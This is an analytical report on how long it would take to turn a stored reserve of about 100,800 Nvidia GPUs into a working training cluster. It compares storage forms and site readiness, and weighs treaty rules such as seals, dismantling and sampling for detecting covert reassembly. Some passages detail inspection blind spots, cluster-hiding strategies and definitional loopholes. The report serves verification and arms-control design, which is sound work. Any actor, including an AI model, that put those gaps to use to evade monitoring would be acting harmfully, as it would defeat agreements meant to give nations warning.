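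Later racks have been installed faster. CoreWeave says it started its first GB300 systems "in a matter of weeks". The Vera Rubin tray has no cables, hoses or fans inside, so fewer parts can be fitted wrongly or leak. In July 2026 NVIDIA lowered its figure for assembling a tray from five minutes to one.

A stored rack doesn't benefit from improvements made after it left the factory, except those in firmware and software. A GB200 rack from early 2025 may still have the original couplings and cartridges, so an inventory should record when each rack was built and whether anyone has replaced these parts. The owner also needs newer firmware than the rack came with, which is another reason to keep the stored firmware copies up to date.

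### From delivery to first use

Three deployments have public dates for both the delivery of racks and their use.

| Deployment | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, GB200 | First rack shipped, late 2024 | Open to customers, February 2025 | 2–3 months |
| Oracle in Abilene, Texas, GB200 | First racks delivered, June 2025 | Site running by September 23, 2025 | Less than 4 months |
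| CoreWeave, Vera Rubin | Racks shipping, May 31, 2026 | Customer's cluster started, early September 2026 | About 3 months |

CoreWeave's GB200 interval includes the period of early faults and the work of turning a new kind of machine into a rental product. *Dell Launches Early AI Infrastructure Offering for Enterprise Demand* (Wang, 2025) provides the basis for the start date, placing Dell's first GB200 shipment seven months before its first GB300 delivery in mid-2025. The interval ends on the day CoreWeave opened the racks to customers, who may have needed more time to start training.

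In Abilene, the racks arrived before the site was finished. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers by satellite, found that the first building was not quite finished in late June 2025. Oracle (2025) described the campus as "already up and running" in September, and RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* reports that two buildings were live and that early training and inference had begun. The time from delivery to first use therefore includes construction, and it ends when part of the site began work, not when one job ran across all of it. Epoch AI now lists 824 megawatts of computing equipment in Abilene, with its latest satellite image from July 2026. If Oracle reached that total in 13 months, it added about 63 megawatts a month. At that pace, a reserve drawing 190 megawatts would take three months.

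The Vera Rubin case shows that validating one rack can take far less time than starting a cluster. Converge Digest's *Dell Ships Liquid-Cooled Racks with Vera Rubin NVL72 to CoreWeave* (2026) reported the shipments on May 31, and CoreWeave (2026) announced a fully validated rack the next day. Mentat puts the time from delivery to validation at about six and a half hours, which is possible for a rack tested at the factory but too short for a 147-hour test. The first customer cluster started about three months later, according to Patrizio's *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (2026). CoreWeave probably spent much of that time waiting for more racks and preparing the network. The customer first used the cluster to run a model rather than train one.

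All these intervals include work that the owner of a complete reserve on a prepared site would not have to do. They also come from projects with new hardware, skilled teams and close help from Nvidia. They are consistent with a start-up time of two to three weeks but don't confirm it. The closest match is Colossus, which took 19 days from first rack to first training, though it is unclear how many GPUs that training job used.

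### How many GPUs need repair

Manufacturers rarely publish early-failure rates, so the calculation has to use the fault rate of a cluster already in operation. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' main memory caused another 72. Together, these 220 faults equal 1.3 per 100 GPUs over the 54 days. At the same rate, the reserve would have about 25 GPU faults a day, or 351 during a two-week start-up.

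New or newly moved hardware usually fails more often than hardware that has run for months. The table's middle row therefore assumes about three times Meta's failure rate, and the last row assumes poor storage. Each repair is assumed to take four hours of labor, including diagnosis, replacement and a new test. The last two columns give the share of the reserve that could join a job before any repairs, excluding every server with a bad GPU and every rack with fewer than 16 good trays.

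| GPUs that fail | Number | Technician-days | Ready without repair: servers | Ready without repair: racks at 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 351 | 176 | 97% | 89% |
| 1% | 1,008 | 504 | 92% | 86% |
| 5% | 5,040 | 2,520 | 66% | 29% |

If 1 percent of the GPUs were bad, 50 technicians would finish the repairs in ten working days, and the first job could start on most of the cluster while they worked. A shortage of spare parts might limit repairs more than a shortage of labor. The 1,008 bad GPUs would be spread over about 990 compute trays, nearly twice the 504 spares that Lenovo's guideline suggests. If the spares ran out, technicians could combine the good halves of two damaged trays into one working tray.

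At a 5 percent fault rate, racks do much worse than servers because most racks have at least three bad trays. The owner could take the good trays from the worst racks and use them to replace bad trays in the others. Fewer than 4,000 swaps would produce about 1,140 full racks with 82,000 GPUs. If each swap and retest takes two hours, the work would take under 1,000 technician-days, much less than repairing every faulty GPU.

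A cluster this large will almost never have every GPU working at once, since at Meta's rate another one fails about every hour. An agreement should therefore define "the whole cluster" as a percentage of the GPUs, such as 90 or 95 percent. If interruptions of every kind grow in proportion to the number of GPUs, one would occur about every 30 minutes. A ten-minute trial job would still have a better than 70 percent chance of finishing, so poor reliability would slow later training far more than it would delay the first job.

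If nobody knows how long or how well the reserve was stored, an analyst should use the whole range in the table, from a few days of repairs to ten weeks for 50 technicians. With 200 technicians, the upper figure would fall to 13 working days. The calculation assumes that parts fail independently, but a shared fault such as hardened seals could stop hundreds of racks at once.

A small test would narrow the range considerably. If inspectors pick 300 GPUs at random and all of them work, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the reserve is faulty. That sample would fill 38 eight-GPU servers or 75 compute trays. These should preferably come from different production batches and parts of the warehouse, because units stored near each other tend to share faults.

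## Estimating total time for each storage form

If power and cooling are ready, the owner of the example reserve could probably use either complete racks or eight-GPU servers to start a training job on all 100,800 GPUs about four weeks after deciding to. Loose chips could take either five weeks or more than a year, depending mainly on whether the owner already has servers for them. At a site without power, all three forms take at least four months and possibly three years, because finished hardware can't run until the site has electricity.

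### Inputs and results

Few of the inputs are measurements. In the table, "measured" figures were recorded on real projects, "inferred" figures were calculated from published ones, and "assumed" figures are planning values.

| Input | Low (weeks) | High (weeks) | Basis | Section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing complete racks | 2 | 12 | Assumed | Reinstalling racks that arrive already assembled |
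| Installing eight-GPU servers | 2 | 7 | Assumed | Reinstalling eight-GPU servers |
| Fastening finished modules | 2 | 7 | Assumed | Turning loose chips into working servers |
| Waiting for boards and switches | 0 | 16 | Assumed | Turning loose chips into working servers |
| Building servers in a factory | 3 | 27 | Low inferred, high assumed | Turning loose chips into working servers |
| Coolant pipes and CDUs | 4 | 80 | Low assumed, high inferred | Providing coolant and heat rejection |
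| Power | 15 | 156 | Low inferred, high partly measured | Reinstalling eight-GPU servers; Providing electrical power |
| Start-up | 2.3 | 8.7 | Assumed | Starting the cluster and repairing faults |

The high figure for power is the sum of the average 128-week wait for a large transformer, which is the only measured average in the table, and an assumed 28 weeks for installing the transformers and finishing the hall. The low figure comes from Colossus, where site work probably took about 103 of the 122 days. The low figure for cooling assumes that the owner has CDUs and factory-made pipe in storage, and the high figure assumes an 18-month wait for CDUs.

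Each low estimate below uses the low value of every input, and each high estimate uses the high value. The step that takes longest is in brackets.

| Storage form | Prepared site | Unprepared site |
|---|---|---|
| Complete NVL72 racks | 4 weeks (start-up) to 21 weeks (installation) | 17 weeks (temporary power) to 165 weeks (large transformers) |
| Eight-GPU servers | 4 weeks (start-up) to 16 weeks (start-up) | 17 weeks (temporary power) to 165 weeks (large transformers) |
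| Loose chips | 5 weeks (start-up) to 54 weeks (building servers) | 17 weeks (temporary power) to 165 weeks (large transformers) |

Each prepared site in the table is equipped for its storage form, so only the site for racks has coolant loops. The unprepared site has no power or cooling for the reserve, though it may have an empty building.

### Complete racks at a prepared site

On the fast schedule, the first trucks arrive after five days. Three shifts of 200 workers then install all 1,400 racks in a little over nine days, so the last rack is in place on day 14. Start-up takes another 16 days, and the first job to use the whole cluster starts on day 30.

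That is 25 days after the first truck arrives, compared with 19 days at Colossus for a first job that may have used fewer GPUs. The fast schedule is therefore plausible, but the owner needs 600 trained workers and a matching set of firmware, and crews must already have laid the 200,000 cables between the switches.

The owner would probably also have to remove other computers from the hall first, since few companies would leave 190 megawatts of powered, liquid-cooled space unused. If removing an old rack takes half as much labor as installing a new one, the same crews would need about five more days.

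On the slow schedule, 200 workers work one shift a day. They have never handled liquid cooling and need two shifts for each rack. Installation takes 56 working days and ends in week 12. The start-up team is also new and needs two months, so the first job starts in week 21.

### Loose chips at an unprepared site

The fast schedule for loose chips assumes finished modules and a second warehouse full of servers that lack only their GPUs. Three hundred technicians fasten the modules to their boards in 11 working days, while another 300 put the finished boards into servers. The servers ship to the site as they are finished, and crews could have the last one in its rack after about three weeks. But the site takes 15 weeks to prepare, even with an existing building and rented generators, so the servers sit idle for most of that time. Start-up adds 16 days, for a total of about 17 weeks.

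On the slow schedule, the owner has only bare packages and has to order everything else. The boards and switches take 16 weeks to arrive. Meanwhile, the factory tests its soldering line and bakes the first batch of chips. Building the servers at the slower factory rate takes 27 weeks, and moving and installing the last of them takes two more, so the hardware is ready in week 45. Power is not ready until week 156. Start-up takes another two months, so the first job begins in week 165, after the finished servers have stood idle for more than two years.

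In these schedules, the hardware and the site are either both quick to prepare or both slow. A country might instead find generators quickly but have to order every part for its servers. Its site would be ready in week 15 and its servers in week 45, so with a two-month start-up the first job would begin in week 54. If it had stored complete servers instead, they would be running in week 24. Storing loose chips would therefore add 30 weeks of warning, even though the site was unprepared.

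The slow schedule also assumes that the owner can get NVLink switches. If the owner can't, the schedule has no reliable upper limit. An owner with bare packages, every other part and a fast factory could finish at a prepared site in about eight weeks, so an inspector should not count on a shortage. That figure allows four days for baking, a week for trial runs, 19 days for production, a week for the last deliveries and 16 days for start-up.

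### How the site changes the order

At a site with no power, storage form doesn't affect the total time if preparing the site takes longer than 45 weeks, the longest hardware time considered here, and work on the servers starts early enough. Building a new data center on empty land usually takes more than 45 weeks. Storage form matters most when the owner can use an existing building.

The type of building can even reverse the order. Racks would go from joint first to last if the owner's hall had enough power and cold air for the whole reserve but no coolant loops. Eight-GPU servers would take 4 to 16 weeks there, as at any prepared site. Loose chips would take 5 to 54 weeks, because the factory would build them into air-cooled servers. Racks would take at least 6 weeks if the CDUs, pipe and busways were all in storage, and up to 89 weeks if the owner had to wait 18 months for CDUs.

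This advantage for servers is limited. Few air-cooled halls can supply 203 megawatts, and the owner of the racks could also have stored liquid-to-air units, which use the hall's existing air conditioning. The racks would then need little more than new power cables.

Smaller halls are much easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts can power about 5,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers, so the reserve would fill 21 such buildings. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of the same number of chips, which could join other groups in a large training run because of advances in training across separate sites. Splitting the reserve would let 21 crews work at once, but the training software would have to run over slower links, and most of the buildings would already have tenants.

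An old factory can fall between the two kinds of site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes a planned data center in Lordstown, Ohio, at a Foxconn plant that already has a substation. Epoch expects the site to reach no more than 300 megawatts, and the reserve would need a grid connection of 230 to 260 megawatts. If the substation could carry that load, the owner would avoid the longest wait in the estimate, though the hall would still need switchgear and cooling. An analyst should therefore list what a site lacks, since "unprepared" could mean a delay of four months or three years.

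### Changing four inputs

The next table starts from a middle case, in which 200 experienced workers install the racks on one daily shift. Installation takes 5.6 weeks, the first trucks take five days, and start-up takes 16 days. The last column shows the same racks at a site that needs a year of work. The decimals are there only so readers can check the sums.

| Change | Weeks at a prepared site | Weeks at a site that needs a year |
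|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 8.6 | 54.3 |
| Twice as many GPUs, same workers | 14.2 | 54.3 |
| One-tenth as many GPUs, same workers | 3.6 | 54.3 |
| Twice as many workers | 5.8 | 54.3 |
| 5% of GPUs fail and 50 technicians repair them all | 18.7 | 64.4 |
| Racks start work in stages | 3.6 for the first tenth, 8.6 for all | Depends on when the first power arrives |

**Number of GPUs.** The number of GPUs affects installation time only if the workforce doesn't grow with it. A reserve of a million GPUs would take 200 workers more than a year to install, but 2,000 workers could do it in the original 5.6 weeks. Providing a site would be harder, because the reserve would draw 1,900 megawatts, while the largest AI data center that Epoch AI lists, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246. A reserve of 10,000 GPUs would draw only 19 megawatts and could fit into part of an ordinary commercial campus. The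 formula doesn't adjust the table's site estimates for the number of GPUs, so they would be too long for a reserve that small.

**Installation crews.** Adding workers saves less and less time, because start-up takes 16 days however many there are. Doubling the workforce from 200 to 400 saves almost three weeks. Going from 600 workers on three shifts to 1,200 would save less than five days, and crowded aisles might prevent even that. An inspector who learns that an owner has hired hundreds more installers should shorten the estimate, but by weeks at most.

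Hardware failures from poor storage can delay a rebuild more than a shortage of installers can. In a cluster of 82,000 GPUs, if 5 percent fail and 50 technicians repair every one, the first job starts ten weeks later. Moving working trays between racks instead would take the same technicians about four weeks.

Crews usually can't deal with this problem while the site is delayed, because they can't fully test a liquid-cooled rack without power and coolant. But an owner facing a year of construction could set up a test bay elsewhere. A bay for ten racks would draw about 1.4 megawatts. If each group of ten took a day, the bay would test all 1,400 racks in 20 weeks, well before the site was ready. The extra ten weeks in the last column would then shrink or disappear.

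An agreement's definition of "the whole cluster" also has to allow for spares. If the job uses 64 GPUs per rack, only 89 percent of the reserve is in use, so the cluster would never count as complete under a 90 percent threshold. Counting spares that are switched on and ready to join the job would allow the cluster to meet the threshold.

**Phased start-up.** Operators can start using part of a data center while crews build the rest. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a survey of the data center industry by Pilz and Heim, calls this common practice. In the middle case, workers install the first 140 racks in three days, and those racks could be training less than four weeks after the decision.

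Later racks would join as they passed their tests. If each rack started work 16 days after its installation, the cluster would complete the equivalent of 2.8 weeks of full-scale computing before the last rack joined, or about a fifth of a 100-day training run. The real gain would be somewhat smaller, because software would have to restart the job with more GPUs each time a group of racks joined.

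### Where the formula misleads

In the formula, installation can overlap with site construction. Crews can build servers in a factory during construction, but they can't install them in a hall that has no floor or is full of dust. Racks must also stay disconnected while crews flush the coolant pipes. If the owner can't install anything until the hall is finished, the totals for unprepared sites grow by 2 to 12 weeks for racks and 2 to 7 weeks for servers, including servers built from loose chips. The lowest estimate then rises from 17 weeks to 19, and crew size affects the total even at a site that takes a year to prepare.

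The formula overestimates the time when start-up overlaps with installation. On the fast schedule for racks, only the last week of tests would have to wait for the whole cluster, so the first job could start after about three weeks instead of four.

The extremes in the table are also less likely than they look. The low estimate holds only if every step goes well, and a single missing part can delay the rebuild. The high estimate assumes that a government waits in an ordinary queue for transformers, although it could seize some or take over a working data center. An analyst can get a likely date by estimating the time for one specific site and owner.

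### Construction times of large data centers

Recent projects suggest the range for an unprepared site is about right. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest sites. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the projects Epoch tracks. The estimate for the reserve is four months to a little over three years.

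The low ends of the ranges differ because the four-month figure assumes an existing building and generators, as at Colossus, while many of Epoch's sites started as bare ground. Epoch also tracks much larger projects, following each until it reaches a gigawatt, about four times what the reserve needs from the grid. If GlobeSt's range measures the time to reach a gigawatt, a smaller site could be ready sooner.

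The high ends are close, but they measure different things. Epoch AI starts counting at the first visible land clearing or construction, so its figures exclude any earlier wait for permits or a grid connection. A government in a hurry could waive its own permits, but it would still have to wait for a factory to make the transformers.

One figure in Epoch's method is closer to reassembly time. When satellite images show a finished roof, Epoch assumes the building will start operating 150 days later, after workers have fitted out the interior, installed the racks and connected the network. If power or cooling equipment is still missing by then, Epoch waits for evidence of both. The 150 days are about 21 weeks, the same as the high estimate for racks at a prepared site.

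The match is partly a coincidence. Epoch's figure is a default for commercial projects and includes electrical and cooling work that is already done at a prepared site. The period it covers also ends at the first sign that a building is drawing power, which can come well before a job runs on every GPU. Still, the comparison suggests that 21 weeks is ordinary and that finishing in four would be exceptional and require preparation.

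Construction can be faster. *Compute at Scale* reported in 2023 that large projects typically finished in under a year if the builders followed best practice, though that was before the longest waits for power equipment. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends 2025-2027* reviews weekly images of 138 projects. The fastest appears to be a Meta site, where the first structures stood eight weeks after workers began clearing the land on April 27, 2025. As a group, Meta's 11 projects were slower than the industry average, so SynMax concludes that the construction method matters more than the company.

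Builders can greatly overestimate how long a project will take. Bond's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor's slide deck, reports that xAI had heard Colossus would take 24 months, six times as long as it took. An inspector who asks a contractor how long a site needs may therefore get an honest estimate that can't be used as a minimum, because it is based on a customer who follows the usual steps.

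### Estimates for covert and emergency clusters

Published work on secret AI projects focuses more on how large a cluster a country could hide than on how quickly it could build one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centers and scattered chips as one of four verification tasks. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 GPU).

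The reserve is larger than that in computing power. Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt by Epoch's figures, so 190 megawatts of similar hardware would provide about 225,000. A country that wanted to hide its cluster might use only part of the reserve at each site. The hardware work at a site would then take days rather than weeks, but having to avoid large deliveries, extra workers and new power lines could easily add more time than the smaller size saves.

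The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the size of a much larger covert project for its scenario of a US-Chinese agreement. According to the estimate, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly seven times the reserve. The year is for acquiring chips, and reassembly would take additional time afterward. With seven times the workers and a prepared site, installation would take no longer than for the reserve, but a site of about 1,270 megawatts would be hard to hide. The project would more likely consist of many smaller clusters, each with its own reassembly time.

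Emergency programs would work in the open and could use existing buildings. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that bringing computing resources under one organization would alone probably move the growth of training runs forward by about a year. This estimate measures progress against a trend, not the time needed to build a cluster, but it supports the idea that taking over working data centers is much faster than building new ones.

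The same labor limits apply when countries move chips into monitored sites at the start of an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions a staged option in which parties would centralize and declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. Ten days would be realistic if the largest clusters stayed in place and inspectors came to them. Moving a cluster the size of the reserve and restarting it would take at least four weeks, even if the new hall were already prepared.

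In models of such agreements, a few weeks can affect whether cooperation lasts. *AI Breakout Time* proposes designing a pause so that others could catch a violator well before it reached dangerous capabilities, as the Iran nuclear deal tried to do. In Gan's illustrative example, voluntary cooperation can't be sustained if a country has less than 6.89 months to respond to a secret advance, and two years into a pause it has only 5.74 months. If the violator could make no progress until its stored chips were running, and inspectors noticed on the first day, five weeks of reassembly would bring the response time back to about 6.9 months. A real violator would probably keep working on other computers, so the gain would be smaller.

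## Rules on storage form and signs of reassembly

An agreement can increase the warning time by making a reserve slower to rebuild, or by making sure inspectors notice sooner when the owner starts:

**warning time = reassembly time − time before inspectors notice**

Rules on storage form change only the reassembly time, sometimes by very little. If the owner of the example reserve has a prepared site and a second warehouse of matching servers, storing the GPUs as loose modules instead of in complete racks adds about one week. Seals and cameras don't slow the work, but they can give more than a week of extra warning, because inspectors who visit once a month could miss an entire four-week rebuild.

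### Six possible rules

The table compares each rule with storing complete racks next to a prepared site. The costs are based on assumed prices of $4 million per rack and about $6 an hour to rent a B200.

| Rule | Time it adds | Cost to a lawful owner |
|---|---|---|
| Store GPUs as loose chips | 1 to 33 weeks | Repeated assembly and some damaged GPUs |
| Take the trays out of racks | 1 to 5 weeks | About 38,000 hours of labor to put them back |
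| Keep the reserve far from powered sites | A few days | About $400 million in lost rent for each month of delay |
| Seal and count complete racks | None | Inspectors' visits and supervised maintenance |
| Limit CDUs and other site equipment | 2 to 68 weeks for racks, none for air-cooled servers | Delays to ordinary data centers |
| Destroy surplus chips | As long as replacing them takes | About $5.6 billion |

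**Loose chips.** An owner could obey this rule and still keep 12,600 servers without GPUs in another building, so the agreement would also have to cover eight-GPU boards and NVLink switches. That seems manageable because there are fewer of them than GPUs and Nvidia controls the design of the switches. For GPUs already in servers, the rule can't sensibly require owners to take them apart beyond finished modules. Unsoldering a GPU and soldering it back would use up the three rounds of heat that the industry standard allows, so only new chips could be stored as bare packages.

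**Separate trays.** Owners could fairly complain that this rule risks damaging thousands of connectors to delay reassembly by a few weeks. A milder version would remove only the nine NVLink switch trays from each rack and put them in another party's custody. Crews would handle 12,600 trays instead of 37,800. This version would make training less efficient but wouldn't reliably delay the first job, because the GPUs could still train over the ordinary network, as GPUs did in Nvidia's certification runs.

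**Distance from powered sites.** Trucks can cross most countries in days, so distance matters mainly because it gives inspectors a chance to see the trucks. The distance rule would burden companies like Amazon that keep finished racks near their data centers. An agreement could exempt racks that have a declared site and an installation date within, say, 60 days. Storing the reserve in a neutral country would add more time, since the owner would need the host's consent to remove it, but the host might keep the reserve. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) discusses this problem for verification equipment and concludes that a host state can always seize a site by force.

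**Seals on complete racks.** An owner who decides to leave the agreement can cut the seals and be training in about four weeks, but other countries would know on the first day if cameras watched the racks or the seals reported remotely. The number of seals is manageable, since the reserve has 1,400 racks and the IAEA checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Maintenance is harder, because an owner has to open racks to test them. Harack and colleagues raise the same problem for sealed groups of running chips, where an inspector might have to attend every repair, and they say the cost needs more study.

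**Site equipment.** Limiting sales of coolant distribution units would delay liquid-cooled racks only if the owner's hall lacked coolant loops. It would not delay air-cooled servers, and it would slow every company building a liquid-cooled hall for permitted work. An agreement could instead require suppliers to report large orders without limiting sales. Baker proposes monitoring purchases of data center equipment in this way. Reporting doesn't slow a rebuild, but it can reveal one months before deliveries begin.

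**Destruction.** Only destroying the chips removes the reserve for good. A government might refuse because it would have no reserve if the other side cheated. The two sides could destroy their chips in matched stages, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they eliminated more than 2,600 missiles under a 1987 treaty. Baker suggests having inspectors watch the destruction and cameras record it, so that an owner can't report chips as melted and keep them.

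Baker's alternative is to hold chips in storage until they are obsolete and then destroy them. This is less effective because better algorithms make old chips more useful. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result falls by about a factor of three each year. At that pace, a training run that needed 900,000 GPUs when the reserve went into storage would need 100,000 two years later. An agreement that also restricted AI research would slow this decline, but a cap on stored chips should still fall over time.

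### Rebuilding time and ease of counting

A cluster takes longer to rebuild from smaller storage forms, but there are more items to count and they are easier to move. The table uses an assumed weight of 200 grams for a bare package with its packaging, and an assumed truckload of 20 tonnes of packages or 12 racks.

| Storage form | Items to count | Truckloads | GPUs gone if one item is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
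| Bare packages | 100,800 | 1 | 1 |
| Eight-GPU servers | 12,600 | 315 | 8 |
| NVL72 racks | 1,400 | About 120 | 72 |

Counting is less of a problem than the second column suggests, because inspectors can use random samples. If 1 percent of the reserve were missing, inspectors would have to ask for about 230 bare packages or 210 racks, chosen at random from the owner's list, to have a 90 percent chance of noticing. The numbers are close because the sample size depends mostly on the share missing.

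The same arithmetic works for a whole country or the world. Baker calculates that if the world has 2.5 billion chips and a serious violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 of them, inspectors would need to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of detecting it. With today's total of about 20 million frontier chips, they would need to examine only 470 to 4,700. Sampling only detects listed chips that have gone missing, so it would miss any that were never listed.

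Bare packages are also harder to inspect than racks. To read a chip's serial number, an inspector may have to open its moisture-barrier bag, and the chip's floor life starts once the bag is open. Inspectors could avoid this by watching the owner pack the chips and sealing the boxes themselves. On later visits, they would check the seals and open only a few boxes each year.

Small storage forms are clearly easier to move unnoticed. The entire reserve fits on one truck as bare packages but needs more than 100 truckloads as racks or servers, which gives a camera or a witness many more chances to notice. Large size is no guarantee against smuggling, since a complete rack reached Shanghai and smugglers reportedly took servers apart to move them, but it does make it harder to move a large number of GPUs in one night.

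Whether same-day notice or dismantling adds more warning depends on how often inspectors visit. If they come every four weeks and rely on nothing else, an owner with a prepared site could start rebuilding just after a visit. In the worst case, inspectors would then have no warning with complete racks and one week with loose modules and matching servers. Same-day notice from seals or cameras would raise this to four weeks for racks and five for modules, so it adds up to four weeks of warning, compared with one week from dismantling.

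Dismantling looks much more useful if the owner has no matching boards or servers, because it could then add as much as 33 weeks to the rebuild. An agreement should require it only if inspectors can also count those parts. Dismantling always makes the reserve easier to move, and an owner who already has the parts could avoid the delay.

### What published proposals say about stored chips

None of the main proposals appears to set different rules for loose chips, servers and racks. They mostly count chips or computing power, and they focus much more on chips that are running than on chips in storage.

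Baker goes into the most detail about warehouses. Owners could keep AI chips only in declared factories, data centers, storage sites and destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. Inspectors would choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. A site would have to hold each chip for a minimum period, so that its operator couldn't always claim that a missing chip had just left. Inspectors would also check the design of storage buildings to make sure nobody was using them as data centers. This check is very important for complete racks, because a "warehouse" with 200 megawatts of power and working coolant loops is a prepared site, and racks stored there could be started up without being trucked anywhere.

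Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each meant to work even if the others fail: security features in the chips, devices that tap network traffic, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The network taps and power sensors have nothing to measure while a chip is switched off. Verifying a reserve in storage would depend mostly on the last three layers, which rely on people, together with physical inspections and records of who has held each chip.

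Those layers might work better for detecting a rebuild than for detecting secret research, because a rebuild can involve more people. The fastest schedule for racks needs 600 installers, plus drivers, electricians and network engineers, while OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, by Baker and colleagues' count. Each extra person might reveal the work, though a government can choose loyal workers and watch them closely.

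*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Its article on consolidating chips comes closest to a rule on storage form. The article defines a covered cluster as a set of interconnected chips, and calls only for a "reasonable effort" by governments to monitor sales of loose ones. The drafters were thinking of hobbyists and expected few loose chips to remain uncounted. But under a literal reading, a warehouse of 100,800 unconnected packages might not be a cluster at all. The article also aims to bring the vast majority of AI chips into monitored facilities, which would presumably include those in such a warehouse. Even so, a drafter should close the gap by counting chips whether or not they are connected.

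Scher and Thiergart, also writing for the institute, argue for tracking chips from the factory onward instead of searching for data centers. This approach suits stored accelerators especially well, because a warehouse has none of the power lines or cooling plant that reveal a data center. They also describe a tamper-proof enclosure with a small security processor that would report a chip's location. They estimate that the enclosure would take one to two years to develop, and that making enough of them and fitting them to existing chips would take another year. Fitting them requires physical access to each chip, so a counted reserve that nobody is using would be a convenient place to start.

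The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues compares enclosures around a single chip, a "pod" of dozens to hundreds of chips (such as Nvidia's 72-GPU rack), a shipping container and a whole data center. The comparison covers how to verify what running chips compute, not how long reassembly takes. The report favors pods for many purposes because developers train and run large models on groups of about that size. For storage, its reasoning would support sealing racks whole, since a sealed rack could go straight into a monitored data center if the agreement later allowed its use.

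### How large an uncounted stock could be

These rules apply only to accelerators that inspectors know about. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives an idea of how many they might miss. It estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is nearly three times the example reserve of about 225,000, and the interval runs from 1.3 to seven times the reserve.

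The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling becomes public. Public allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumed that these cover between 10 and 80 percent of the real total, and also allowed for false reports and for chips that never reached China. This method gave a median of 530,000. A separate calculation, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells, gave a median of 700,000. The two methods support each other only partly, because they use some of the same cases.

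Nvidia carried out something like an inspector's stock check on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's survey of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 is half the example reserve. Nobody has proved that the missing GPUs went to China.

Epoch's estimate counts smuggled chips, and buyers are probably using most of them. The Chinese government may also know where many of them are. The 660,000 figure is a reasonable guide to how inaccurate trade records can be, but not to the size of a secret reserve. If a country entered an agreement with 660,000 undeclared chips and declared only the example reserve, storage rules would cover just a quarter of the total.

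The first declaration therefore deserves more effort than later ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement keeps new chips out of unmonitored channels, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner, but has identified the buildings for only 15 percent. Inspectors would need to know the building for nearly all of them.

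### Signs that an owner is rebuilding

The equipment that takes longest to obtain gives the earliest signs, but it also has the most other uses.

| Sign | Time before the first job | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Order for three or four large transformers | About 2.5 years | A utility is replacing old ones or supplying a factory |
| Request for a 230–260 megawatt grid connection | 1 to 6 years | An ordinary data center or a smelter |
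| Order for 120 or more row CDUs | 3 to 18 months | A new liquid-cooled hall for permitted work |
| New dry coolers or chillers outside a building | Weeks to months | A factory, or an older data center replacing its equipment |
| Dozens of mobile generators | Weeks to months | A late grid connection, or repairs after a storm |
| Hundreds of new installers | 1 to 3 months | Any large installation project |
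| Deliveries of racks or servers | 2 to 4 weeks | An owner moving stored racks to a site that finally has power |
| Broken seals on the reserve | About 4 weeks | A declared sale, a repair or a fire |

Researchers disagree about how useful cooling equipment is as a sign of reassembly. Koopmanschap and Barten call it the main feature that separates data centers from other buildings. Scher and Thiergart expect a determined government to be able to hide it. They make a similar point about power, noting that 5,000 H100s need about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. The disagreement is largely about scale. Running the whole reserve in one place would take about 165 one-megawatt dry coolers, which would be hard to miss in satellite images, but a site with a twentieth of the reserve might look like any other commercial building.

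The early signs alone are weak evidence of reassembly, because ordinary data center growth produces them too. Suppose a country has 100 large halls under construction, and only one is for the reserve. If the owners of that hall and half of the other 99 place bulk orders for coolant distribution units (CDUs), inspectors who follow up every order will visit about 50 sites to find the one they are looking for. They would also learn a lot about the plans of about 49 other companies, which is one reason owners might resist the rule.

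Inspectors can learn more from comparing a site's capacity with its declared accelerators than from any single order. A hall with 210 megawatts and coolant loops throughout can hold 1,400 racks. If its owner has declared only 700 racks, inspectors can ask what will fill the other half. Companies plan buildings long before they order servers, so spare capacity alone isn't suspicious. But a lawful owner should be able to name the supplier and the delivery month, and inspectors can check both with the supplier.

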